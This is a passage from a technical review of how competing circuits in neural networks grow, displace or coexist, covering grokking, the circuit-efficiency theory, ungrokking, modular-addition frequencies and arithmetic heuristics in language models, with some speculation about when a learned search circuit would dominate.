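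Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, offered this as an explanation of grokking. Pope compared two attention heads that each memorize one example with a single head that handles both. Training strengthens the single head twice as often, and each separate head also deteriorates while the network trains on other examples. Pope expected narrow circuits to merge repeatedly into slightly broader ones until a single circuit computed the rule.

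Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that most networks probably do learn this way, but that this should produce smooth improvement, so grokking needs a more unusual explanation. Shah suggested that an arithmetic table may allow only two solutions, memorization and the exact rule, with no intermediate solution for circuits to merge into. Only one example supports each memorized answer, so memorization might stop at a probability of, say, 95%. Reducing the remaining error would then favour the rule, which can easily reach 99%.

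The measurements by Nanda and colleagues fit parts of both accounts. The generalizing circuit grew gradually, as Pope expected, but it grew alongside the stored answers, and nothing suggests that they merged into it. If a circuit's growth depended only on how often it is useful, the generalizing circuit would have dominated from the start. A likely reason it didn't is that it needs several stages to work together, and a product of several small factors grows slowly at first.

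#### A race between pathways

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked out exactly the advantage of shared circuits in a type of network whose gates switch whole pathways on and off. The network receives inputs from several sources and sends outputs to several destinations, and each source-destination pair is a separate task. It can reach zero training error by giving each task its own pathway, or by sending all the tasks through the same hidden layer.

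With ten sources and ten destinations, there are 100 tasks. At equal weights, a hidden layer shared by all 100 tasks learns 100 times as fast as one used for a single task, because every task contributes to its gradient. The input and output layers learn ten times as fast. If a network contains both shared and single-task pathways, the shared one fits the data first and leaves little error for the others to learn from.

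Sharing also lets the network do tasks it never trained on, since any source can reach any destination through the common layer. In simulations, this worked reliably once the network had trained on about 40% of the combinations. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with real images, using up to 10,000 tasks that they made by rotating the inputs and rearranging the outputs. But the race requires small initial weights. Networks that started with large weights fitted the training tasks without much change to their hidden layers, and failed on the untrained tasks. The researchers also set the gates themselves, so the experiments don't show whether a network would learn to send its tasks through a common pathway.

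#### The optimizer can change the result

So far, each step has been proportional to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent. Muon, an optimizer DeepSeek used to train V4, rescales each update so that the strong and weak directions in a weight matrix move at about the same speed. If every factor in the two-circuit example moved at the same speed, the two-factor circuits would end at 0.65 and 0.35 instead of 0.91 and 0.09.

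Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, repeated the routing experiment with seven sources and seven destinations, training on only 14 of the 49 combinations. Plain gradient descent found the shared solution, which also handled the other 35 correctly. A simplified version of Muon fitted the training combinations just as well, but it memorized them one by one and did poorly on the rest.

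In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit also had one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. Gradient descent relied mainly on the digit, while Muon relied more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, gradient descent learned the pixel first, and Muon now did better because it learned both features at once. An optimizer that amplifies leads helps the stronger feature, whether or not that feature generalizes.

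### Frequencies in modular addition

Researchers can watch this kind of competition among the frequencies that networks use to add numbers on a circle. Any of these frequencies could help with the sum, and researchers can measure the strength of each from the first training step.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how frequencies compete within single neurons. The network had 512 hidden neurons and added numbers modulo 23, for which there are 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's random initial weights mix all 11, but by the end of training one frequency dominates in each neuron.

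For each frequency, a neuron's input weights contain a wave of some height α and its output weights a wave of height β. The two waves support the right answer only if the shift of the output wave is twice that of the input wave. The angle *D* measures how far they are from this alignment. While all the weights are small, and for neurons that square their input, the heights grow approximately as

dα/d*t* = 2*p* × α × β × cos *D*

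dβ/d*t* = *p* × α² × cos *D*

where *p* is the modulus. Training also turns the waves toward alignment. Better alignment speeds up growth, and larger waves align faster, so a small advantage feeds on itself. He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal heights, the one with the smallest initial misalignment will, with high probability, come to dominate. When the heights differ as well, a frequency that starts out larger also has an advantage.

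These squaring neurons are a real example of the three-factor case. A frequency's contribution to the logits is proportional to α × α × β, and once the waves are aligned it follows the growth law for *L* = 3. He and colleagues found that a few neurons with well-aligned waves outgrew the others and dominated the output. The more common ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and block negative ones, have only two factors, α and β, and networks of them ended up with nearly equal strengths. This is roughly what the table above would predict, though the researchers didn't specifically test the number of factors.

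In this early phase, the frequencies in a neuron hardly affect each other. The network's outputs are still so small that no frequency has noticeably reduced the error, and the one that eventually dominates just grows faster than the others. When He and colleagues trained on only part of the addition table, the weaker frequencies also kept growing until weight decay removed them. Each dominant frequency dominated only within its own neuron. Different neurons settled on different frequencies, and together they covered all 11.

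#### Which frequencies survive

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead studied a whole network, trained to add numbers modulo 59. Of the 29 possible frequencies, typically only three to five remained after training. Frequencies that were stronger in the initial random weights survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85.

To test whether initial strength was the cause, Ding and colleagues changed it for one frequency at a time. A frequency they made much stronger than the rest survived in nearly every run, while one they made much weaker rarely did. A simple classifier that used each frequency's initial strength and early growth told survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy. Unless the test contained equal numbers of each, this is little or no better than guessing that every frequency dies, which would be right 83% to 90% of the time with three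 to five survivors out of 29.

In runs of 30,000 steps, the gradient on the frequencies peaked after about 100 steps and was close to zero after 1,000, so the shared error ran out early. After that, it was mainly weight decay that shrank the losing frequencies, which no longer helped reduce the loss. Without weight decay, all of the frequencies survived, and the network failed to generalize.

The network also needed several of the surviving frequencies together. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency in a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. This matches the clock-face example, in which a single frequency puts the right answer only slightly ahead of its neighbours. A frequency that widens this margin reduces the error left by the others, so it keeps receiving gradient.

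An early lead also did not always decide the outcome. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues erased every frequency except the one that usually finished strongest. The network rebuilt others from nothing and ended with four. But when they left in the two that usually finished strongest, the network solved the task with just those two. A new circuit's growth depends on how much error the established circuits leave.

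### A search circuit that arrives late

An optimizing circuit would probably lag behind heuristics early in training, because it needs several stages that are of little use without each other, while a heuristic may need only one. By the time the optimizing circuit formed, heuristics would already have fitted the easier examples.

A small extension of the two-circuit model shows what might happen when a search circuit appears after a heuristic has reached full strength. The heuristic gives the right output, 1, on 90% of examples and outputs 0 on the rest. The search circuit outputs 1 on all of them and starts with a strength of 0.001. Only the 10% of examples that the heuristic gets wrong still have an error, so the search circuit gets a tenth of the push it would have had in an untrained network. If each circuit has two factors, the search circuit takes about ten times as long to grow. If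 the heuristic covered 99% of the examples, the search circuit would take about a hundred times as long, and if the heuristic covered all of them, the search circuit would never start growing.

Under squared loss, the late search circuit still wins completely. As it grows, the total output on the easy examples rises above 1, the error there becomes negative, and gradient descent weakens the heuristic. Training ends with the search circuit at 1 and the heuristic at 0. The hard examples, though a minority, therefore cause the search circuit to produce the entire output on the easy examples as well.

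This takeover depends on two details of the example. First, the search circuit is active on every input. If the network ran it only on the hard examples, the heuristic would keep handling the easy ones, and search would have the bounded share that some writers expect. Second, squared loss penalizes outputs that are too large. The logarithmic loss, which language models use in most of their training, doesn't penalize extra confidence in a correct answer. With this loss, the search circuit would add its support on the easy examples, and the heuristic would keep its strength unless weight decay reduced it.

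A search circuit would have a better chance of competing with heuristics if it served many tasks that would otherwise each need their own. Every task would then add to the circuit's gradient, as in the network with shared pathways. But that gradient would exist only if the circuit formed early enough or the heuristics left enough error. In the chess book, leaving the arrows off some pages would be one way to provide that gradient.

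## Circuit efficiency: when one circuit takes over and when several share control

Weight decay can reverse a circuit's early lead because it penalizes large weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a theory of grokking that also predicts when the losing circuit should disappear and when it should keep contributing to the output.

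"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" calls a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. A circuit that gives the right answer a logit of 10 with a norm of 20 is more efficient than one that needs a norm of 40 to do the same. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making all its logits larger, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance. A more efficient circuit reaches that balance at larger logits.

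### Three ingredients and a simulation

According to the theory, grokking occurs when a network can fit the training data with either a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The memorizing circuit therefore dominates at first. Once the generalizing circuit has formed, gradient descent can lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

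Varma and colleagues built a simulation that included little besides these conditions, to check whether they are enough. Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits, and there are 113 possible answers. Both tables give correct answers on the training examples, but the memorizing table gives wrong answers with high confidence on test examples. Gradient descent adjusts only how much each table contributes to the output.

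Each circuit's strength is the product of two factors. The memorizing circuit's factors start at 0 and 1, and the generizing circuit's start at 0 and 0.005, so the generalizing circuit's gradient is initially one two-hundredth as large. At a strength of 1, the generalizing circuit has a norm of 1 and the memorizing circuit has a norm of 2.

With these settings, the simulation grokked. The generalizing circuit started to grow noticeably around step 2,500, then displaced the memorizing circuit, and the total norm fell. When the researchers raised the generalizing circuit's norm to 4, making it less efficient than the memorizing circuit, it never grew and test loss stayed high. When they instead gave both circuits the same starting factors, test loss fell along with training loss, so there was no delay.

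The researchers chose the speeds and norms by hand, so real networks may not meet the conditions. Measurements by Nanda and colleagues support the condition that the generalizing circuit learns slowly, since that circuit kept growing in their network long after training accuracy was near perfect. But in the smaller networks that Song and Ye trained, memorizing was slower than generalizing. The time their networks took to memorize random answers depended almost entirely on how much of the network's storage capacity the answers filled. According to their fitted curve, filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes through the training set, and filling half takes about 3,100.

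### When the most efficient circuit gets everything

Efficiency determines which circuit ends up stronger, but the weaker one might still keep some influence. Varma and colleagues proved that whether it does depends on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights (Theorem D.4).

Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by *c* multiplies its output by *c*^κ. In a plain network of ReLU layers without bias terms, κ is the number of layers. Let *P* be the circuit's norm at a strength of 1. Running the circuit at strength *w* means scaling its weights by *w*^(1/κ), so its norm becomes *w*^(1/κ) × *P*. The quantity to minimize is then

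training loss + (α/*q*) × the sum over all circuits of (*w*^(1/κ) × *P*)^*q*

where α sets the strength of weight decay and *q* sets the kind of norm. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so *q* = 2. (In general, the *L*_*q* norm is the *q*-th root of the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to the power *q*.)

If all the circuits produce the same logits on the training examples, the theorem gives two cases for the lowest total:

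- If κ ≥ *q*, every circuit whose *P* is above the minimum gets a strength of 0.
- If 0 < κ < *q*, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to *P*^(−*q*κ/(*q*−κ)).

For two circuits with norms of 1 and 2 under ordinary weight decay, this gives:

| κ | Ratio of strengths | Share of the more efficient circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1.5 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
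| 2 or more | all to one | 100% |

At κ = 1, sharing can reduce the penalty. Suppose the two strengths have to add up to 1. Leaving out the constant α/2, the penalty is 1² = 1 if the efficient circuit gets everything, but 0.8² + (0.2 × 2)² = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 if the strengths are split 0.8 and 0.2. The penalty grows with the square of each strength, so the first bit of strength given to the inefficient circuit adds almost nothing, while the last bit given to the efficient one adds much more. At κ = 2, each circuit's penalty is *w* × *P*², and the same split gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so sharing increases the penalty.

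Filan, who discussed the theory with Varma on the AXRP podcast, compared this to investing. An investor does best by spreading money over several investments when there are diminishing returns, and by putting it all into the best one when there are increasing returns.

A circuit made of *L* equal factors, like those in the earlier growth law, has κ = *L*. The number of factors therefore affects both how an early lead grows and whether weight decay eventually allows more than one circuit to persist.

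κ could determine whether an optimizing circuit's control keeps growing or its share stays bounded. Suppose that a search circuit has a norm of 1, and heuristics that give the same outputs on the training data have a norm of 1.1. The search circuit would end up with 55% of the strength at κ = 1. At κ = 2 it would end up with all of it, so even a small advantage in efficiency would be enough for a complete takeover.

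#### An efficient circuit can still get stuck

The theorem describes the weights with the lowest total loss, but gradient descent may not reach them. When κ is above 2, each small addition to a very weak circuit's output requires a large increase in its squared norm. Take κ = 4, with the same norms of 1 and 2, and suppose the memorizing circuit has already settled at the strength where the loss and weight decay balance. The generalizing circuit then grows only if it has at least one-sixteenth of that strength. Below that level, weight decay shrinks it faster than the loss strengthens it, even though switching to it completely would lower the total loss.

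A search circuit that formed late and started out weak could have this problem too, even if it were more efficient than the heuristics.

When κ is below 2, there is no such barrier, but training can still take a long time to reach the optimum. The simulation with the inefficient generalizing circuit used κ = 1.2, for which the theorem implies a share of one-ninth of the total strength for that circuit. The circuit did not grow in the published run, but even a one-ninth share would have been too small to correct the test answers.

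#### Where the assumptions fail

In the theorem, circuits have separate weights and interact only when their logits are added together. Varma told Filan that this is "completely unrealistic", though the simplified model makes good predictions. In networks that memorize and later generalize, much of the parameter norm comes from the same weights before and after the shift to generalizing, far more than chance would produce. Varma suspects that both circuits use whichever weights happened to start large. If so, strengthening one circuit could directly damage or help the other, which the theorem doesn't account for.

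Circuits also change as they grow, whereas the theorem treats each one as a fixed calculation that can only be scaled up or down. Varma expects that a network with spare capacity would often copy a circuit instead of scaling up all of that circuit's weights, and that one memorizing circuit can turn into another.

Real circuits also rarely give identical outputs on the training examples. If they did, test accuracy should jump from 0% to 100% as soon as the generalizing circuit's logits exceeded the memorizing circuit's. In practice, accuracy passes through intermediate values because the generalizing circuit is more confident on some examples than on others.

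Memorization can also survive because it fits training examples that the rule can't. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some of the training examples. The network eventually learned the true pattern and answered nearly all new examples correctly, but it still remembered the wrong labels. No rule for the true pattern could have produced those labels, so the memorizing part kept reducing the loss however efficient the rule was.

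### The critical dataset size

A circuit that computes the right answer for every pair of numbers doesn't have to change when the training set grows, so its efficiency should stay the same. A memorizing circuit has to store something new for nearly every added example. If it already stored the old examples as efficiently as possible, the extra storage should make it less efficient.

For a handful of examples, memorizing probably requires smaller weights than computing the rule. Varma and colleagues concluded that there must be a *critical dataset size* at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Training should favour the generalizing circuit above that size and the memorizing circuit below it. The theory doesn't predict what the size is, but it does predict that changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't move it, because that changes the penalty on both circuits by the same proportion.

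With κ = 1.2, each circuit's share of the strength depends on the cube of the ratio between their norms. The generalizing circuit gets 89% of the strength if the memorizing circuit requires twice its norm, 50% if the norms are equal, and 11% if the memorizing circuit requires half its norm. Because the model's answer depends only on which logit is highest, test accuracy can change abruptly while the strengths change gradually.

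To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, the task on which Nanda and colleagues had traced the generalizing circuit. They got networks that could only memorize by giving every training pair a random answer. They got networks that only generalized by using large training sets, and checked that the circuit's cosines accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the weight decay to get a range of norms and compared networks with similar logits.

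Memorizing networks needed larger norms as the training set grew, while generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every training set size. But efficiency varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones. Among generalizing networks, part of this variation may come from which frequencies they use. Because efficiency varies, two networks trained on the same number of examples can have different critical training set sizes.

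#### Ungrokking: the takeover reverses

If efficiency decides the competition, shrinking the training set should bring memorization back. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they could add perfectly, then continued training them on only a subset, which the networks could already answer with the rule. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs still dropped to near zero while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%, an effect they called *ungrokking*.

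Accuracy dropped sharply as the subsets got smaller. Networks kept the rule when trained on somewhat larger subsets, and accuracy was intermediate only in a narrow range of sizes in between. As the theory had predicted, changing the strength of weight decay hardly moved the transition. Networks also ungrokked on many of the other arithmetic and rearrangement tasks tested, and on most of these the transition again didn't depend on weight decay. Varma recalled in the interview that weaker weight decay slowed ungrokking, though the paper doesn't report this.

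Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory, because other explanations of grokking don't easily account for it. If a network groks because it learns a good representation of the numbers, or because it drifts into weights that happen to generalize, removing training examples shouldn't undo that. Ungrokking also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets an old task when it trains on a new one, because here there was no new task and there were no new examples.

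A circuit can therefore lose control after gaining it. A general circuit that displaced many special-purpose ones during varied training could itself be displaced if later training covered only a few situations, even if it handled all of them perfectly.

#### Semi-grokking: both circuits keep a share

Near the critical size, the theorem allows either one circuit to take over completely or both to remain. If both remain, test accuracy should rise late in training but stop well short of 100%. Varma and colleagues called this outcome *semi-grokking* and looked for it in 200 training runs, using ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs.

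At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one where test accuracy settled at 83%. In many other runs, accuracy stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data and then rose to 100%. One network with 1,532 training pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million passes, until its norm suddenly dropped and it generalized completely. The researchers suspect that it had found a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit. Some of the networks that ended in semi-grokking might have done the same with more training, so they are weak evidence that circuits can share control permanently.

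The ungrokking runs are better evidence that circuits share control. Among networks with similar norms, the ratio of the generalizing circuit's logit to the memorizing circuit's rose smoothly by six orders of magnitude as the training set grew. This looks more like the case with κ below 2 than like one circuit taking over. The measurement is crude because it counts everything outside the cosines as memorization and tends to overstate the generalizing circuit on training examples.

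Varma later suggested another test in the Filan interview. If κ is low enough for circuits to share control, a little memorization should remain even with a large training set, leaving a small gap between training and test performance. Varma said this gap exists and that researchers should be able to predict its size from the measured efficiencies.

#### The outcome depends on the starting point

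One semi-grokking network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of roughly 70%. Networks that had already learned the rule on the full table ended at about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs, so keeping the rule took about half as much data as learning it, or less. On small datasets, networks that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from random weights had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

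The critical size is also different from the smallest training set on which a network groks in a reasonable time. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put that threshold at about 25% of the table. The semi-grokking experiment used only 12% to 16% of the table, and some runs took millions of passes to generalize. A network that fails to grok on 20% of the pairs may not have trained for long enough.

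Singh and colleagues found that a teacher network can help another network generalize. They trained the teacher to add modulo 113, then used its output probabilities as extra targets while training a second network to add modulo 107. The second network generalized from 20% of its addition table, which it failed to do without the teacher even after twice the usual amount of training.

### Grokking without weight decay

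In the theory, efficiency matters because of weight decay. But some networks grok without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a small two-layer network to add modulo 23 using plain gradient descent and squared loss. The network grokked without weight decay, and its parameter norm rose during training. The same happened with a network trained to learn a quadratic function. The researchers accept that there is a fast memorizing solution and a slow generalizing one, but they reject the claim that the generalizing one takes over because it needs a smaller norm.

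In their explanation, a network can at first fit its training data "lazily", making small changes to its weights that leave its internal features almost as they were at random initialization. If those features are poorly suited to the task, the network fits the training examples without generalizing. It generalizes only when its features change, which happens more slowly.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because smaller weight changes can then fit the data. Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove the delay by changing only this constant in several kinds of network, including the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In that transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and making training lazier brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps because it forces the features to change.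 But the transformer left the lazy regime early in training and still grokked later, so laziness can't be the whole explanation.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding error is one reason networks often need weight decay to grok. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits, which doesn't change any of its answers. Without weight decay, the logits grow until rounding affects the computed loss. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. So when the correct logit is about 16 higher than all the others, the computed probability of the right answer rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. The gradient then no longer strengthens the right answer, and learning can stop before the network has generalized.

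Prieto and colleagues prevented these rounding errors by replacing the exponential in the formula for probabilities with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay on modular addition and other standard tasks, and their weight norms rose substantially. They also removed the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down, which eliminated the delay. One transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps. In their view, weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from wasting updates on larger logits.

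Other results without weight decay are weaker evidence about displacement. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes a network that learned modular addition perfectly without it, but the network trained on 80% of the addition table, and with that much data generalization is often not delayed. Singh and colleagues also got grokking with no weight decay and a rising norm, but training on the teacher's probabilities changed what their network had to fit.

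#### Does this refute the theory?

Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues think makes their explanation incomplete but not wrong. They speculate that gradient descent also favors efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does, and that the speed of grokking depends on their combined effect. That would explain why grokking is slower with less weight decay but can still happen with none.

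A rising weight norm alone doesn't show that the generalizing circuit was less efficient, because a network can become more efficient while its norm rises if its logits grow fast enough. Prieto and colleagues cite work by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li on networks in which scaling all the weights by *c* scales the output by *c*^*L*. Once such a network fits its training data, gradient descent with the logarithmic loss tends to increase the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one, divided by the norm to the power *L*. This ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

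The reply works less well against the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, which used squared loss, because Lyu and Li's result doesn't cover that loss. At least in those small networks, something other than a preference for small norms seems to have produced the rule.

For networks trained with weight decay, the efficiency theory still has good support. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives mathematically a fast phase in which the network fits the data and a much slower one in which weight decay reduces the norm. Also, neither rounding errors nor slow feature learning obviously explains why a network would return to memorizing when its training set shrinks.

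Filan proposed finding a network that groks without weight decay, then shrinking its training set to see whether it ungroks. Varma agreed that the theory predicts it would, provided that some other form of efficiency is involved. For example, a circuit might have an advantage because it uses fewer weights or tolerates interference from other circuits. Parameter norm alone would then be a poor predictor of which circuit takes over. Leon suggests that the competing explanations of grokking may partly describe the same process at different levels, but notes that nobody has unified them yet.

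### Beyond arithmetic

In modular addition, the competing circuits are unusually distinct, with apparently little in between memorizing the answers and learning the rule. Varma and colleagues expect larger networks on realistic tasks to contain many kinds of circuit, with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Control would then probably shift in many small steps rather than all at once. Varma also thinks semi-grokking would be very hard to observe in such networks, because it requires two distinct kinds of circuit with almost equal efficiency.

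Efficiency is also harder to define in such networks. In a network trained on arithmetic, each circuit can fit all the training examples by itself, so comparing their norms is fair. A language model needs spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and no single circuit supplies all three. The same problem would arise when comparing a search circuit with heuristics that each cover only some situations. The fair comparison is between the search circuit's norm and the combined norm of all the heuristics it would replace, using only examples where the circuit and the heuristics give equally good outputs.

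## Cases in which competing circuits coexist or help each other

The theorem on circuit efficiency doesn't cover circuits that give different outputs on the training examples, and researchers have found several such circuits still active in trained networks.

### Wrong labels that only memorization can fit

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to add modulo 97. They trained it on half of the addition table, with 35% of those answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network fitted nearly all the training examples, including the wrong answers, and also got nearly all the unseen pairs right.

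Addition relies on regular waves, so the researchers scored each neuron by how regular the wave in its weights was. The neurons fell into two groups. When the researchers removed the least regular neurons first, the network lost the wrong answers but could still add. When they removed the most regular ones first, it lost the ability to add but kept the wrong answers.

With weight decay set to 5, the network still memorized some of the wrong answers. At 15 it memorized none, and its training accuracy settled near 65% because it gave the true sum wherever the label was wrong. The hidden neurons square their input, so κ is 3, and the theorem would rule out the two circuits coexisting if both fitted the same examples. The wrong labels sustained memorization only while fitting them reduced the loss by more than the weight decay penalty on the extra weights.

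Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's signal, instead left the memorizing neurons in place and reduced their output. A circuit can therefore survive in the weights after losing most of its influence on the model's output.

Memorizing and generalizing solutions can also coexist in a weaker sense. According to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), some training sets make both stable, so the weights could settle into either. That alone doesn't show that a single network would keep both, as the network with wrong labels did.

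### Arithmetic by many heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four large language models, with up to 70 billion parameters, do arithmetic with a large collection of heuristics rather than one exact algorithm. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get both boosts. The actual prompt activates many such neurons, and their small boosts add up to give 158 the highest logit.

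About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Of these neurons, 91% could be matched to a recognizable pattern. Switching off every neuron of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that type covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The heuristics in the remaining neurons were still enough to produce the right answer on most of those prompts.

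Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved between steps 23,000 and 143,000 to check whether the heuristics had displaced an earlier mechanism. The final set of heuristics developed gradually. At every stage, removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched the prompt brought accuracy close to zero, which suggests that no separate mechanism contributed much. But step 23,000 was the earliest copy that did arithmetic well, so the heuristics could have competed briefly with another mechanism before then.

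The heuristics coexist because each covers only some prompts and rarely determines the answer alone. It is less clear why no exact algorithm replaced them, since Llama 3 8B still makes arithmetic mistakes that such an algorithm would have reduced. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may rely too much on simple strategies they learn early. Gradient starvation could cause this, though their experiments didn't test it. The models also process numbers such as 226 as single symbols, which makes it harder to learn the digit-by-digit methods that people use.

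### Mistakes that another mechanism corrects

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) identifies three mechanisms a language model can use to answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". A positional mechanism locates "pie" in the second clause and returns the name from that clause. A lexical mechanism retrieves the name attached to "pie". A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to "Ann".

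The researchers altered the models' internal signals so that each mechanism would give a different answer. With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism controlled the output near the beginning and end of the list. It accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where its signal was too blurred and the other two mechanisms compensated. The lexical mechanism also has a gap, because a transformer of this kind can't use later words when it processes a word. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has no information about "tea" and can't attach the two there, so answering "Who loves tea?" requires the pointer.

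Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed this pattern, and a simulation that combined all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the predictions of the model it imitated. The experiments used trained models, so they don't show the order in which the mechanisms developed. But the blurred middle positions would have left an error that could strengthen the other two mechanisms.

A correcting mechanism may also develop later than the one it corrects. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a behaviour on which Pythia models fall below chance within the first 3,000 training steps and then recover. It attributes the dip to a temporary imbalance between computations that develop at different times. In Pythia 160M, the loss on ordinary text kept falling while this behaviour got worse.

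Coexisting circuits don't always improve a model's answers. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models could close the right number of parentheses in a line of code. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b was almost 100% accurate on the test, while the whole model averaged 96%. Less reliable components were adding support for wrong answers. Increasing the influence of the most reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100% on part of the task.

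This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which training simply amplifies the best circuit. The test contained only a few kinds of print statement, while training rewards a component for its effect on all text. The unreliable components may be useful elsewhere, or these errors may have been too rare in training to create much gradient. Rai and colleagues found that their change didn't harm general coding performance, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the errors were too rare.

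A narrow circuit can persist beside a broader one that handles the same problems. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes an arithmetic test with one circuit for two-number problems and another for three-number problems, where the three-number circuit handled both kinds. Researchers usually average over all examples, which can merge such circuits into one, so earlier studies may have missed some cases of coexistence.

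### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues reconstructed a method that adds the angles of two numbers, which became known as the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that some networks use a different algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for opposite numbers because their average is the centre, where all the lines meet. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums.

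At one frequency, the Pizza gives answer *c* a logit of

|cos(ω(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(ω(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The second factor is the Clock's logit, and the first factor shrinks it when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Modulo 59, the first factor for numbers 29 apart is 0.03 at frequency 1 but almost 1 at frequency 2, so frequency 2 can handle pairs that frequency 1 can't. In one network, Zhong and colleagues got 32.8% accuracy when they kept a single frequency and 91.4% when they kept three.

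Zhong and colleagues also reported that networks switch sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as attention gets more influence, and that some might combine the two. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They trained 703 networks of each type and found that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks had nearly identical first layers, which both matched the Pizza's averaging. The first layer of a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published matched it too.

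This is strong evidence that the two algorithms never competed in these networks, and it suggests revising the middle step of the earlier reconstruction. The dispute doesn't affect the coexistence of frequencies. However, the newer networks were trained on 90% of the table, so they are better evidence about which method a network ends up with than about how one circuit displaces another.

### A strategy that helps its rival

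*In-context learning* is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that this ability can appear during training and later fade. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer to find out why.

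The network was given two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a third picture, which always showed one of the same two characters. Each of the 12,800 characters kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of the matching picture or use the label it had memorized for that character. To see which strategy it used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the input. Copying then gives the swapped label, while memorization gives the label from training.

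The network learned to copy labels from the input before it learned to recall them from memory. It had both strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then memory took over. The later strategy was still a hybrid, because the network remembered the right label but could usually produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the input.

Both strategies use the same second layer, where attention heads find a label and copy it to the output. For the copying strategy, heads in the first layer link each label to the picture before it. During the switch, these heads start attending to their own position instead. The researchers put the finished second layer into versions of the network saved earlier in training. Versions saved from the point where copying first formed onward behaved almost exactly as before.

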